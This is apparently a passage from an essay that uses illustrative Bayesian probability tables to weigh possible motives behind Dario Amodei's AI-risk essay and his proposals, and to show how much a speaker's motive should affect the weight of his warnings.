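| Anthropic delayed a model with no incident to force it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It waits 14 days when he recommends 60 to 90 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| All five multiplied together | 1 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

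Capture gets a 1 for the prospectus because a calm prospectus suits a firm that wants favourable rules but not one that uses fear to attract investors. The short waiting period is somewhat surprising if Amodei meant exactly what he recommended, so it supports every explanation except conformity. It isn't very surprising, because a sincere chief executive might also choose a short wait if his rivals weren't waiting at all.

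The observer now multiplies each starting probability by its number in the bottom row, then divides each product by their total, 120, so the results add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Start | Multiplied by | Gives | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere report | 30% | 1 | 30 | 25% |
| Policy-motivated signalling | 25% | 3 | 75 | 63% |
| Career concerns | 10% | 0.375 | 3.75 | 3% |
| Conformity | 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 4% |
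| Industry capture | 25% | 0.25 | 6.25 | 5% |

On these numbers, Amodei is most likely a campaigner who believes in the danger but overstates it somewhat to get a law passed. The observer shouldn't rely heavily on this result, because it depends largely on the prospectus, which was a poor match for his public statements. Without the prospectus finding, the probability would be 45% for the campaigner and 36% for the sincere speaker.

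The fall in capture is sturdier, since three separate findings count against it and only the short wait counts for it.

### A sceptic and a sympathiser

A sceptic and a sympathiser would weigh the same findings differently. Before seeing the findings, the sceptic puts the chance of capture at 50% and of sincerity at 10%, while the sympathiser puts them at 10% and 60%. They also disagree about some of the ratios, though both accept the earlier ones for career concerns and conformity. These numbers are illustrative too.

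| Finding | Sceptic: policy | Sceptic: capture | Sympathiser: policy | Sympathiser: capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in 2013 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Calmer prospectus | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Federal law as a minimum | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unforced delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 14-day wait | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied together | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.048 |

The same arithmetic gives these results, rounded to the nearest percentage point:

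| Explanation | Sceptic: start | Sceptic: end | Sympathiser: start | Sympathiser: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere report | 10% | 8% | 60% | 63% |
| Policy-motivated signalling | 20% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Career concerns | 10% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Conformity | 10% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Industry capture | 50% | 36% | 10% | 1% |

Both of them treat the 2013 record and the request for a federal minimum as evidence against capture. The prospectus makes both more inclined to think Amodei adjusts his words for legislators.

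Each of the other two findings changes only one person's view on capture. The sceptic gives the delay a ratio of 1 because a company that has just held a record share sale can afford six weeks. He might add that the shares rose about 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although they had been below their issue price the week before and one day's trading proves little. The sympathiser gives the 14-day wait a ratio of 1 because she thinks any lab acting alone would have chosen a short wait. They agree on all these facts, so arguing about them may not settle their disagreement.

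A larger sacrifice might change that, such as Anthropic continuing to delay its next model well past January while a rival took its customers. If the sceptic thought such a delay only a fifth as likely under capture as under the other explanations, his probability for capture would fall from 36% to 10%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Amodei took part in the 2013 debate, worked on AI risk in 2016, and gave an interview about it in 2017. Someone who gives each of these a ratio of 0.5 for capture and multiplies them gets 0.125, but that result treats the three as independent evidence.

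But a person who was worried in 2013 would probably still be worried in 2017, whatever his reason for writing an essay in 2026. Once the observer knows about 2013, she might expect each later record with probability 0.9 if he is sincere and 0.8 if he is serving his company. Each later record then has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and all three records together have a ratio of 0.40. Most of what she can learn from his early views comes from the first record.

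Sceptics can make the same mistake. The redactions, the limits on what evaluators may see and the 14-day wait could all follow from Anthropic's wish not to fall behind OpenAI, so a sceptic who has already counted that wish should not count them as three more pieces of evidence. Similarly, a dozen news articles about METR's report add nothing to the evidence in the report itself. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours, but their endorsements weren't independent, because each could see what the others were doing.

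The table of five findings has a milder form of this problem. Three of the findings come from what Amodei announced in one essay, which he knew critics would read for signs of his motives.

### Treating mixed motives as rivals

Amodei could have several motives at once, but the probabilities above assume he has only one. They have to add up to 100%, so raising the probability of policy means lowering that of sincerity or capture. He might believe the danger is a 6 but call it a 7.5, adding 1 point to move Congress and half a point because the rules would suit Anthropic.

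The observer could add a sixth explanation, that he mostly means it and exaggerates a little for both reasons. Suppose she gives it 40% at the start and reduces the others to 20% for sincerity, 15% each for policy and capture, and 5% each for career and conformity. A speaker with these mixed motives would probably have worried in 2013, would sound calmer to investors, and might well accept a short delay, though not one as long as he recommends. With ratios of 1, 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.5 for the five findings, the mixed explanation rises from 40% to 50% and remains the most probable. It is also the least interesting, because it would have remained plausible given almost any evidence.

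Asking about each motive separately is more useful. The observer might be 90% sure that Amodei believes AI could be catastrophic, 60% sure that he chose some of his words for legislators and 40% sure that commercial interest affected them. These figures can add up to more than 100% because he can have several motives at once. The American Conservative similarly grants that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions" and then argues that his plan would create a cartel.

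Amodei's strategy makes his commercial and safety motives especially hard to separate. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company gets its rivals to copy its safety practices, and he admits that this works better for a company in the lead. If he is right, whatever helps Anthropic commercially also helps him make AI safer. Evidence that a proposal benefits Anthropic is therefore consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief in this strategy. Only a choice between the two aims would help tell them apart, such as a safety measure that made Anthropic lose its lead for good. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points", but Mowshowitz thinks it only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

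### Believing what it pays to believe

The hardest case is a speaker who has deceived himself, like the shareholder who comes to believe the 6 he keeps repeating. He may have accepted weaker evidence for conclusions that suited him. He passes most tests of sincerity and might even give up money for his belief.

Suppose the first observer splits her 30% for sincerity into 20% for a speaker who followed the evidence and 10% for one whose interests shaped his beliefs. If all five findings fit both explanations equally well, their probabilities fall to 17% and 8%. The odds between them are still 2 to 1, and more findings of the same kind would not change that.

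The 2013 record should help a little, because Amodei had no AI company then whose interests could have shaped his fear. But Anthropic depends much less on that fear than on his belief that a careful company can build AI safely, and that the world is better off with such a company near the front. In the November essay he says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His fortune depends on that belief, which would make it hard for him to notice if it were wrong. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't.

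The direction of Anthropic's mistakes can reveal more here than a search for lies. An honest forecaster should be too alarmed about as often as she is too relaxed. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk in one report, and that it had understated its own acceleration in another. Both errors were on the reassuring side, as one would expect if the company's interests had affected its judgement. But two examples are very few, and caution about revealing secrets could explain the second. A fair check would compare all of Anthropic's published risk judgements, including those that turned out too gloomy, with what outsiders later found.

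Self-interest can also inflate a fear. Someone who runs an AI lab may enjoy believing that humanity's future depends on him, and I doubt any survey would detect this.

### What a verdict on motive is good for

Whether someone's warning should change our minds about the danger depends on how often he would give it if the danger were real, and how often he would give it if it weren't. Suppose a speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Another speaker would warn with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't, for a ratio of 6. Someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to 11% after hearing the first speaker and to 40% after hearing the second. (These figures are illustrative as well.)

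A suspect motive brings the ratio closer to 1, which weakens the testimony as evidence but does not show that the warning is false. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the speaker would warn more often when there was nothing to fear than when there was real danger. Hardly anyone accuses Amodei of that. A reader who decides that he is only marketing should therefore keep the opinion she had before reading his essay.

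Often she won't be able to tell which kind of speaker Amodei is. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should average their probabilities of making the statement before dividing. The averages are 0.75 if the danger is real and 0.45 if it isn't, so the ratio is about 1.7 and her 10% becomes 16%. This is much closer to the result for the weak witness than for the good one, so even moderate doubt about his motive removes most of the statement's weight as evidence.

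Sincerity doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. A man who is sincerely terrified of every new technology would also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't, so his warning is almost no evidence of danger.

Motive matters less when someone else can check the claim. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's internal data, so readers don't have to take Amodei's word that development there has sped up, though the redactions mean they have to take METR's. Evaluators could also test in a simulation whether a swarm of agents is able to build a large botnet, and they wouldn't need to know why Amodei predicted it.

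Amodei's proposals can also be judged without knowing his motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of the essay range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plan that is nowhere near enough, then takes Amodei's worries at face value and looks for faults in the argument. One serious fault is that a limit on self-improvement would be hard to verify, whether Amodei proposed it out of fear or greed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

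Judging motive is most useful when nobody can enforce a promise. Anthropic could end its 14-day wait at any time. In January it also has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training again, and outsiders will see only part of what it knows. For decisions like these, it matters a great deal whether Amodei wrote what he believes and how much his company would lose if he changed his mind.
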